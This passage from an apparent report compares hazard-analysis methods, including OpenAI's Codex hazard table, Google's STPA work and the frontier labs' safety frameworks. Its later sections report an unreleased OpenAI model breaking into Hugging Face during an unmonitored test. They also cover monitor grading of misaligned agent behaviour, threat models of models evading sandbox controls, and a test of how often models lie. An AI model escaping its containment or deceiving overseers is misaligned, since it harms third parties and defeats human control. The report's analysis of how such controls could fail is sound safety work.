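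| Codex writes code with built-in bias | A programmer asks for code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | 2B | Usage policies; blocking some outputs; documentation; better selection of training data | 2C |
| Codex adds bugs to code that already has bugs | A programmer using Copilot enters code with a mistake in it | 2B | Security scanning; further training; documentation | 2C |

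Another column lists ways to check that the controls work, such as red teaming or repeating the capability tests throughout the product's life. This makes the table more useful than a list of concerns, because readers can challenge each step.

Much of the analysis is debatable. In the weapons row, for example, the controls reduce the severity from 1 to 3 but not the likelihood. Limits on requests would make it slower to build a weapon with Codex, but they probably would not make the finished weapon less deadly. Perhaps the lower severity means that the builder would get only trivial help. In any case, 1E and 3E both require a management review, so the controls do not change the decision.

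The rating of 2 for biased code is also puzzling. The paper's example is a program that assumes everyone is either male or female and therefore misgenders some users. This is unlikely to put several people in hospital, so the rating presumably rests on errors that affect many people. The table's only explanation is that the distribution of harm is critical in this case. Khlaaf and colleagues considered distribution separately because a hazard may fall mainly on one group, but the matrix does not include it.

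None of the three rows covers a safeguard that stops working. An example would be a faulty update that stopped the system from blocking harmful outputs. This hazard would belong under product design, where the paper's examples are poor documentation, an interface that some people can't use, and users who trust the model too much. OpenAI's full list may have included such a failure, since Khlaaf and colleagues say they left out some hazards for lack of space.

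### How tests of Codex fed the ratings

Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they rated any hazards. They acknowledge that this order may seem counterintuitive, but a traditional risk assessment depends on analysts already knowing what the system can do and how it fails, and they did not yet know this about Codex.

OpenAI gave Codex increasingly demanding descriptions of programs and judged the results. Codex could usually keep track of two or three variables that depended on one another, but struggled with four or more. It did well on common exercises and poorly on unusual ones. It failed every time it tried to write code in which several processes run at once and must stay coordinated. The requirements for a whole aircraft were far beyond its abilities.

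Chen and colleagues had measured a similar weakness with artificial problems that combined simple text operations from a set of 13, such as removing every third character. Each extra operation in the description cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so four extra operations would cut it by a factor of roughly 16 to 81.

These results led directly to the E in the weapons row. The reason listed in the table is that Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified problems. Without the tests, a cautious analyst might have chosen D or C, which under the matrix would have meant referring the matter to senior managers or stopping operations.

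The table doesn't explain the B for bugs, but a finding by Chen and colleagues is a likely reason. Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the existing code contained subtle mistakes, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models. The likelihood of biased code is harder to trace to a measurement because the tests in the 2022 paper deal with programming skill. Chen and colleagues report that Codex could produce code reflecting stereotypes, but this doesn't show how often it did.

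The paper acknowledges that Codex's proficiency was uncertain, because a single word in a request could decide whether its answer was correct. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Khlaaf (2022) added that an expert had to interpret and classify the outputs by hand for both the risk assessment and the capability tests. The paper calls the effect of the controls "still an open question", so the last ratings in the table are guesses about safeguards that nobody had yet measured.

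The ratings also apply to only one model at one time. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the weapons hazard could grow as models improved, and they wanted evaluation to continue after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described a model that needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended software and turn them into working attacks. An E rating for that model could not be justified on the grounds that it handles only narrow tasks.

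### Did the analysis affect the release of Codex?

The paper says its authors performed the analysis for the Codex API and describes the approach as the one taken at OpenAI. This is stronger evidence than an academic analysis by outsiders would be, but the paper is not a record of a decision.

Two of the three sample hazards were initially rated 2B, which requires an immediate stop under the matrix. With controls, they fell to 2C, which requires senior managers to accept or reject the risk. The paper doesn't report whether any manager saw the ratings, what they decided, or whether OpenAI delayed or changed anything as a result.

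The paper also does not say which controls OpenAI adopted. It lists many options, including filters, monitoring of unusual use, and delays between suggestions to give programmers time to read them. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing among these using a principle from British safety law, that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing a control's safety benefit against its cost. They do not rank the controls, because the right order depends on the system.

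Chen and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that work on releasing Codex responsibly informed some of their findings about its effects on society. They add that they don't mean to give a full account of any product's safety features. The analysis probably influenced the product too, since the same company was working on both at the same time, but neither paper documents an example.

The analysis reaches level 3 on the four-level scale because OpenAI published its rating scales, its steps and a worked sample. The evidence for that level is thin, since the sample shows only three rows of a longer list. The analysis doesn't reach level 4 because Koessler and Schuett classified it but did not check its ratings against the real system.

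### What OpenAI published afterwards

The analysis had one documented use, in the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's 2023 safety report on that model. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand GPT-4 and its risks. It chose the areas of expertise partly based on risks that researchers had already observed in AI systems, and it cites the Codex analysis as one of two sources for those risks. OpenAI also thanks Khlaaf for comments on a draft of the report.

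The GPT-4 system card lists 12 risks, including false statements, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. It does not rate their severity or likelihood, and it has no equivalent of the Codex matrix to show managers which risks they may accept. But it does report measured effects of OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the Codex table relied on guesses. For example, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

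By 2026 the measurements had become much more extensive. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of the current Codex agent and had the new model continue each one in a simulation. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and flagged 34 cases (0.063%) at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex analysts did not have frequencies of this kind when they had to choose between "probable" and "occasional".

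The Codex and Astra severity scales measure different things. The Codex scale covers injury and other damage. Level 3 on the Astra scale is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and level 4 is behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. A small unauthorised act could therefore get a 4 if it belonged to such a plan, while a fatal but honest mistake might not count on that scale at all. The Astra grades also describe what the model did in a sample of tasks, and don't trace a hazard from its trigger to its controls and the remaining risk.

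For severe risks, OpenAI now relies on the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. The Astra card also records that OpenAI paused non-compliant internal work with the model until that work complied with the new safeguards. The Codex papers record no decision of this kind.

A successor to the 2022 hazard table would fit naturally in OpenAI's reports on its later coding models. The report on GPT-5-Codex gives results for attacks that hide instructions in the material the model reads, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes safeguards in the model and the product. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published tests of how the model handles forbidden content in conversation, but said it did not believe these tests reflected the real-world risk of a model intended for coding. A hazard table for the coding product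 could have covered that risk directly.

This section compares the two Codex papers, the system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and, on narrower points, the reports on the three later coding models. The risk lists and test results in the later documents don't show that OpenAI repeated the 2022 form of analysis, but OpenAI has published many other safety reports and may keep hazard tables internally. The Codex paper is evidence that OpenAI staff carried out one preliminary hazard analysis, but it can't establish what the company does before a release today.

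## Google's use of STPA and failure mode analysis

Google's engineers have used STPA since at least 2021 and discuss it openly. They use it mainly to keep Google's online services running. Google DeepMind does different work, developing the Gemini models, so evidence about outages does not show how its staff assess a model.

### The 2021 pilot

Site reliability engineers (SREs) try to prevent outages and restore services when outages happen. In "STPA at Google" (2021), Tim Falzone, an SRE at Google, and John Thomas, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the STPA handbook, described a pilot study. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) repeats the main figures. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects in a Google service. If they had done the analysis at the start, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

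The pilot was inexpensive. If each engineer spent half the working week on it, it cost as much as employing one engineer for five months, and a major outage at a company of Google's size could easily cost more.

The benefit is harder to judge. Mylius does not say which service the engineers analysed or how they arrived at the number four. The obvious way is to compare the defects with records of past outages and see which ones an early repair would have prevented. But an engineer who remembers an outage will probably look harder at the part of the system that caused it. A stricter test would give the analysts only the original design and count the incidents they missed as well as those they caught. Catching four incidents out of five would be an excellent result, while four out of 50 would be much less impressive, though perhaps still worth the time.

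Thomas also had a professional interest in the method's success. The estimate may still be correct, but it comes from the company and proponents of the method, and the trial had no comparison group.

### An outage in which the software obeyed its design

Google has published far more detail about a 2021 outage. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses it to explain why the company's reliability engineers adopted STPA. The paper does not mention the pilot, so the outage may not have involved the system that the two engineers analysed.

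Google limits how much computing capacity some of its internal software may use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and lowers its limit if it consistently uses less than the limit allows. In STPA terms, lowering the limit is a control action, which becomes unsafe if the new limit is below what the service needs.

The analysts then look for causes in four places:

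- The rightsizer itself may behave incorrectly.
- It may get wrong feedback, or none.
- Its command may never reach the quota system.
- The quota system may behave incorrectly.

Google's engineers had given a lot of attention to the rightsizer's algorithm for cutting limits, but they understood its feedback less well. The figure for current use came from several data collectors and complicated arithmetic. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed but cut the limit to the wrong number.

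This happened to a critical service in 2021. As a precaution, the system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same event, with a delay of 30 days, and reports that there were signs of the coming cut but no engineer was monitoring them.

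An FMEA might have caught the incorrect usage figure, since a careful team could have included a row for "usage figure too low". The missing warning would have been harder to catch, because an FMEA works from a list of existing parts and nobody had built one to send a warning. A control diagram makes this gap easier to see, since it would show a person with the power to stop the cut but no arrow bringing that person any information.

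Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't make clear whether the engineers found this scenario before or after the outage. If it was after, the example shows that STPA can explain an outage whose cause people already knew, which is much easier than predicting one. They say that Google has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. Each analysis took "engineer-weeks", and together they found hundreds of scenarios, which the teams addressed with quick fixes and planned redesign. The article gives no figures for outages before and after the analyses, and many of those scenarios might never have happened even without the fixes.

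The case has some bearing on AI safeguards, which also need computing capacity. If the rightsizer had given the fictional misuse filter too little capacity, the filter would have slowed down, and a chat service that let messages through after waiting two seconds would have kept answering without it. An engineer looking for reliability problems could find that fault without thinking about weapons.

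### Finding a fault before anyone writes the code

A second example concerns a system that Google had designed but not yet built. Theo Klein, an SRE who works on Google Maps, describes it in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of The Prodcast, Google's podcast on reliability engineering. The system would read a file of current road closures, work out what had changed since the previous file and update the map. The design looked simple and its reviewers were happy with it. Klein asked the developers to give him an hour and a half to try STPA on it.

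The analysis began with a loss in which Google Maps sends drivers into a parade. This can happen only if a road closure is missing from the map's database, so the next question was how the software could fail to add a closure that it should have.

Suppose the parade first appears in version 2 of the file. The software compares version 2 with version 1, finds the new closure and tries to add it, but the request and its retries fail. Version 3 also contains the parade, so the software finds no difference between versions 2 and 3 and does nothing. The closure will be missing from the map as long as the file lists it.

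The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map. Comparing each new file with the map itself would remove the problem. Klein says the session found about three gaps of this kind.

This case is better evidence than the quota case in one respect, because the ordinary review had already happened and had missed the fault. But it is a single account from someone who calls himself a convert, and an hour and a half of hard questions from any experienced engineer might have found the same fault. The published reasoning is complete enough for a reader to check every step, so the case reaches level 3 on the four-level scale, at least for this one fault. The quota case also reaches level 3, but neither reaches level 4 because everyone who reported on them worked at Google.

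### A looser version of the method

Google has changed STPA to suit commercial software. On The Prodcast, Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at the company, describes the MIT approach as absolutist because its users design things like nuclear plants and must deal with every scenario they find. Klein's team instead ranks scenarios, considering how many ways a loss could happen and how much it would cost to prevent. It avoids probabilities because they are hard to estimate without many past cases. The team may stop once it has removed four-fifths of the problems for a fifth of the cost.

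Using STPA to choose which scenarios to prevent based on the cost of prevention is sensible for road closures, but it fits less well with the reason Google's engineers give for adopting the method. Reliability engineers normally work with an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have before its developers must stop shipping changes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that privacy breaches and lost data need a budget of zero, and that STPA helps where error budgets can't.

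The difference would matter a great deal if the company used its version on a frontier model. The remaining fifth of the problems could include one that leads to a catastrophe, and ranking losses by the number of ways they can occur would give a low rank to a disaster that can occur in only one way.

### Teaching the reliability engineers

Google's publications describe how far STPA has spread at the company in different terms. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has "adopted" STAMP, the accident theory behind STPA. In *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) at Google*, an introductory page for engineers, Google says it is "exploring" the theory.

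Holthaus, a technical writer who helped build the training, says it started in 2021 with a class of 40 employees. The teachers used well-known cases from other industries, such as the Mars Polar Lander. The engineers said these were interesting but they couldn't see how they applied to software, so the teachers switched to examples from Google.

A two-day workshop on control diagrams followed. The seven attendees brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. Later the team built a three-day workshop covering the whole method. Registration filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Those who came enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems.

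The team responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials, and then with recorded lessons during which engineers fill in templates for their own system. Holthaus does not report whether this worked.

He also explains the value of control diagrams, which are simpler than the data-flow diagrams software engineers usually draw. His example of a data-flow diagram has 33 boxes and a tangle of arrows, while a control diagram for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. In a control diagram with only four boxes, the analysts immediately saw that a controller was not getting the information it needed for its decisions.

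Slides from a reliability engineering conference, published by the computing association USENIX (2025), urge engineers to anticipate incidents at the design stage, using the road closures as an example. In March 2026 Google staff taught STPA to outsiders on two consecutive days (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*; Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026, *STPA for Software Workshop*). That month a Google Cloud engineer also presented a combination of STPA with chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately disturbing a running system to see whether it copes. The slides are in *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), from MIT PSAS, the MIT group that promotes STPA.

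Google therefore has people who can run an STPA and people who can teach it, with several years of experience in both. The half-empty workshop suggests that STPA is still a specialist skill there rather than a routine part of every engineer's work.

### Research on machine learning

Researchers at Google have also looked at whether safety engineering could help with machine learning. They focused mostly on social and ethical risks, such as a product that works badly for some groups of people, rather than on catastrophes.

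FMEA came before STPA. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, including several at Google, proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems, with FMEA as one part. The technique is well suited to internal audits because auditors inside a company can question staff and read design documents. However, the paper does not document an audit that Google carried out on one of its products.

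Two years later, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* asked practitioners what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Four of its seven authors (Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby, Andrew Smart and Negar Rostamzadeh) listed Google or Google Research as an affiliation. Between June and August 2022, the team interviewed 30 people whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees came from six companies, and only two were engineers. Most of the others were researchers, managers or advisers who reviewed products.

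The practitioners usually began an assessment by mapping possible harms. They read about related technologies, brainstormed best and worst cases, or worked through questions that their company had written. These methods somewhat resemble scenario analysis, but they varied by project, and practitioners combined them as they saw fit. Participants from four of the six companies said they had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Coverage was uneven where product teams could choose whether to take part.

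The obstacles they described came more from incentives than from technique. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, and an assessment could delay either. One ethics analyst said of the product teams that "they just want to launch the product". People who found a problem often had no authority to make anyone fix it, and some fixes would take months or years.

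In the second half of each interview, the researchers explained FMEA using a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion. Participants then talked through how they might apply the method to a system they had already assessed. The researchers concluded that both methods could give assessments a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

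These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, and nobody analysed a product. The researchers also removed employers' names from the transcripts, so the answers can't show what Google was doing. Martelaro and colleagues had been less hopeful in an earlier study based on eight interviews, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

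The paper's summary of FMEA reverses the usual detection scale, a mistake that shows how easily a new user could go wrong. It scores the "likelihood of detection" from 1 for least likely to 10 for most likely, then multiplies this by severity and occurrence to rank the risks. A failure that everyone would notice therefore gets ten times the priority of an equally severe and frequent one that almost nobody would notice.

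*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) moved from opinions about FMEA and STPA to applying them. It used both methods on the development of text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. This case is much closer to generative AI than a quota system is, and the analysis covered the process around the model as well as the model itself. However, the paper is a research case study and does not show how Google decides on releases.

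Rismani continued this work with Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon in 2024, using STPA to trace how unsafe control actions could lead to losses. Mylius describes the systems in their case studies as narrow rather than general-purpose.

The techniques remained uncommon despite this work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) wrote in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that people who build products with machine learning still seldom look for hazards before harm occurs, although FMEA and STPA offer systematic ways to do so. This is a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, not a survey, but its claim is consistent with what the 30 practitioners had said.

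### Did the methods reach Google DeepMind?

Google's STPA publications describe quota limits, road closures, cloud systems and internal networks. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that AI is now central to almost every Google product, so some of their analyses have probably covered a system that includes an AI model. But analyzing such a system is very different from assessing what the model could help someone do.

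The nearest documented link between Google's use of STPA and generative AI is MIT PSAS's *STPA for program management* (2025), in which Google staff reported on an STPA of a programme that selects material for training people about generative AI. The analysis does not cover any AI model. Its control diagram shows leaders, a team that chooses the material, representatives of the company's divisions and the product teams. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 hours of work in total. The project shows that Google's staff are willing to use STPA well outside reliability engineering, and that they can do it with few hours of work.

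Neither the reliability work nor the research with Google co-authors provides evidence linking STPA or FMEA to Gemini. Such evidence might be a list of losses that includes mass casualties, or a diagram of who can stop a release and what information reaches them. A sentence in a model report naming either technique would be enough for level 1.

Mylius read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as they stood in 2025. He found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards in any of the frameworks, including DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

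There is no known public evidence that Google DeepMind uses STPA, but it may do so. Its researchers publish many papers, and a relevant one could have been missed. Its staff can presumably attend the same courses as other Google employees, and a team there may have a control diagram for Gemini in an internal file. Google's reliability engineers have given talks, recorded a podcast and run public workshops about STPA, so the company has no general policy of keeping the method private, though it might withhold an analysis of a model's safeguards for security reasons.

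Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method assign one or two people to try STPA on one threat model. He expects somebody who already works in system safety to learn the method within a few weeks. Google could avoid most of that training by lending DeepMind an experienced analyst. Holthaus's account of the workshops suggests that getting the model's developers to make time would be harder.

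## How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say they identify risks

If a company ran an STPA on its models, its safety framework would be the most natural place to mention it. Several frameworks have changed since Mylius read them in 2025. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own. The current documents have detailed rules about who approves a risk assessment and what the company must do when a model becomes too capable, but much less about how the company identifies risks.

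### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It deals only with catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic lists four capability thresholds, each with a threat model behind it:

- A model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
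- A model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic is testing this only for AI research at present.

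Anthropic does not explain in the policy how it chose these four, but it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least these four and give the criteria by which Anthropic chose its threat models. The requirement does not specify a method, so Anthropic could meet it with an STPA that identifies 200 unsafe control actions or with a paragraph saying that staff had discussed the risks and thought these were the worst.

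Anthropic's policy does not list cyberattack, which OpenAI treats as one of its three main categories. Anthropic may have left it out because it thinks cyberattacks seldom reach the scale of a catastrophe, or because it counts some of them as sabotage by AI systems. Readers can't tell, because the policy doesn't list the risks that Anthropic considered and rejected. A preliminary hazard analysis would include a row for cyberattack, with a rating that outsiders could dispute.

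Anthropic's rules are much more specific about who takes part. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company.

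A full outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

Asking colleagues to look for gaps is a good idea, but gaps are hard to find without a fixed structure. People reviewing a list of threat models have to think of the missing item unaided, without the structure that a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) provides.

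### How Anthropic sets a threshold

Anthropic sets its threshold for new weapons at the point where a model can do the work of world-leading specialists. It chose this point because it believes that a shortage of such specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, is the main obstacle for a team with millions of dollars and staff who recently earned doctorates at leading universities.

The policy contains no fault tree, but its argument is easy to redraw as one. The top event is an attack with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. An AND gate below it joins the intention to attack, money, competent staff and rare expertise. The threshold marks the point where a model supplies the expertise. Drawing the tree would make the argument easier to challenge. A biologist might say, for example, that obtaining materials deserves its own box, and that it stops more teams than a lack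 of expertise does.

One of the two conditions in the threshold for automated AI research is that AI progress has become twice as fast, probably because of AI's own contribution. The threshold includes a worked example in which, in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

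Anthropic defines its threshold for the acceleration of research exactly, but does not show why it should be double the normal rate rather than 1.5 or four times. OpenAI has a threshold for much the same risk, and one of its tests is whether developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The baselines differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between twofold and fivefold acceleration is large. Neither company's framework includes a risk model linking the speed of research to the chance of losing control, which would help to decide between the two thresholds.

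Anthropic clarified the wording of this threshold in April 2026 after readers noticed that one phrase had two possible meanings, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It changed the wording again in July after more discussion, writing in the July notes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Frequent revision is reasonable when the subject changes this quickly, but it also suggests that the number came from experts discussing what would be alarming, not from a calculation that others could repeat.

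### What Anthropic borrowed from safety engineering

The policy does not mention any of the five techniques by name. The closest match to scenario analysis is an appendix about Anthropic's competitors, organised around two uncertainties: whether a competitor is close behind, and whether competitors have strong safety measures.

If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, again delaying if necessary. A further entry covers individual safety measures that a competitor has introduced and Anthropic could copy at a similar cost.

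The appendix has no entry for a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which a complete grid would include. Anthropic writes in its introduction that this situation is likely enough to prepare for, and it does so elsewhere in the policy. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic therefore considered several futures to decide what it would do in each, not to find risks it had overlooked.

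Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) draws on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In 2024 it changed how it judged capabilities and safeguards, and said safety cases had inspired the change. The 2026 policy moves closer to safety cases. Anthropic now thinks a fixed list of controls for future models is too rigid, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have controlled each risk.

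The argument still depends on someone having identified the right risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so Anthropic evidently accepts that it has to defend this point. An STPA or an FMEA would be useful evidence for that claim.

Anthropic has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says it wrote in response to California's SB 53. That law requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic.

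### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more explicit entry test. OpenAI treats an AI capability as a "Tracked Category", which it measures for each major release, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
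4. The harm is new, in the sense that the same people could not have done it on that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed the criteria. Meta bases its own criteria on threat scenarios.

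These criteria help to sort risks that somebody has already proposed, but not to identify new ones. OpenAI says it identifies risks through a "holistic risk assessment" that uses its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, other independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It doesn't set out the steps of this assessment, so an outsider couldn't repeat it.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower tier, "Research Categories", for risks that need more study. One of its reasons relates to the second criterion, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. FMEA treats a similar difficulty in the opposite way, giving a higher score to failures that are hard to detect. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons, and anyone building one would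 face other obstacles, such as getting fissile material, but the fact that a danger is hard to measure is a poor reason to give it less attention.

Once a category is on the list, staff write a threat model for it, using information from across OpenAI and from outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on the threat model. A "High" capability significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability creates a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI doesn't say what a threat model must contain or how staff should check that it covers every important route to harm.

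The framework is more systematic about safeguards. Before releasing a model with a High capability, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, and decide how to measure how well each safeguard works and what minimum result it must reach. A Safeguards Report then records the matches, the measurements, the remaining risk and any limitations.

This is roughly the left half of a bow tie, written as a report instead of a diagram. It covers causes and preventive barriers, and usefully adds tests of each barrier. The right half is missing because OpenAI doesn't require staff to write down what would limit the damage after a successful attack. Although it isn't a description of a bow tie, it is the closest either OpenAI framework comes to one of the five techniques.

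### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It counts harm as severe if a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident, which is a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI excludes from the Preparedness Framework.

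This second framework contains more risk management terms. OpenAI says that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, develops risk scenarios and threat models, and carries out risk modelling. It also estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The document doesn't name the processes, list the scenarios, or give a scale for severity or probability. Its numbered tiers describe what a model can do, not how much harm would follow or how likely that harm is. OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex did set out such scales, so outsiders could criticise its ratings line by line. OpenAI may now have a far better method internally, but the current frameworks contain nothing similar for outsiders to criticise.

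### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". To set one, the company first looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. Tests meant to give early warning show when a model is getting close to a level.

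This resembles the backward reasoning of a fault tree, except that a fault tree records every branch. If an analyst considers three ways of getting a pathogen and dismisses one, the tree still shows all three. A capability level records only the conclusion, so readers can't see which paths the company considered.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a more direct route in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It divides risks into malicious use and loss of control, and attaches numerical limits to tests. For example, it aims for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control it uses a test called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure, with a limit of one in two.

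A numerical limit is useful because anyone with access to the model can check it, but its value depends on how well the test predicts the harm. A model that lies in 49% of the cases on MASK would pass, and deciding whether that is safe enough for a model that runs a company's computers requires a separate analysis. The limit on restricted requests has the same problem. If a model answers one in 20, someone who asks 20 times in different words could expect one answer.

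### A cyberattack, step by step

Cyberattack risk illustrates one of these procedures well, because OpenAI published detailed thresholds for it and then had to apply them. The Preparedness Framework lists it as a Tracked Category. The published threat model has two parts. In one, criminals use a model to automate attacks and carry out many more of them. In the other, a model that can act alone for long periods gets past OpenAI's own controls, such as the isolated environment in which it runs. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model evading these controls could undermine its ability to track and limit every other risk.

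A model reaches the High capability threshold if it can, for instance, carry out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Automated tests show whether a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group studies the results, decides whether it needs more evidence, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

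A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical capability, the company's top threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had by then paused work on Astra, along with about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. The threshold led OpenAI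 to slow down despite commercial pressure.

The other part of the threat model turned out worse. That summer, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the break-in and the Astra results as separate developments. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke in. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

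So OpenAI had identified the hazard in writing more than a year earlier. What the public text lacks is the next stage, in which somebody goes through the controls one at a time and asks how each could fail to work. An FMEA or an STPA would have raised at least these questions:

| Question | Technique | What the framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the monitor is not running? | FMEA | Monitoring is a possible safeguard, with tests of how much it catches. OpenAI will review safeguards that seem not to work. |
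| When is it unsafe to start a test? | STPA | Nothing in the sections on testing about how to contain the model |
| How late can an alert come and still be useful? | STPA | Monitors must act within "an acceptable time frame", with no figure |
| Who can stop a test, and does the alert reach them? | STPA | Staff are on call for security incidents. Nothing about whether they can stop a test. |

On the second question, OpenAI's process is circular. Its strictest safeguards apply once a model has reached a threshold or looks likely to, but OpenAI finds this out by testing the model. It rightly tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. The model may therefore be at its most dangerous during the test, before the Safety Advisory Group has decided how dangerous it is. OpenAI can apply the framework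 earlier if its forecasts justify that, but this only helps if the forecasts are right.

In an STPA, the analyst would write something like this:

*The research team provides the command to start a hacking test while no monitor is running.*

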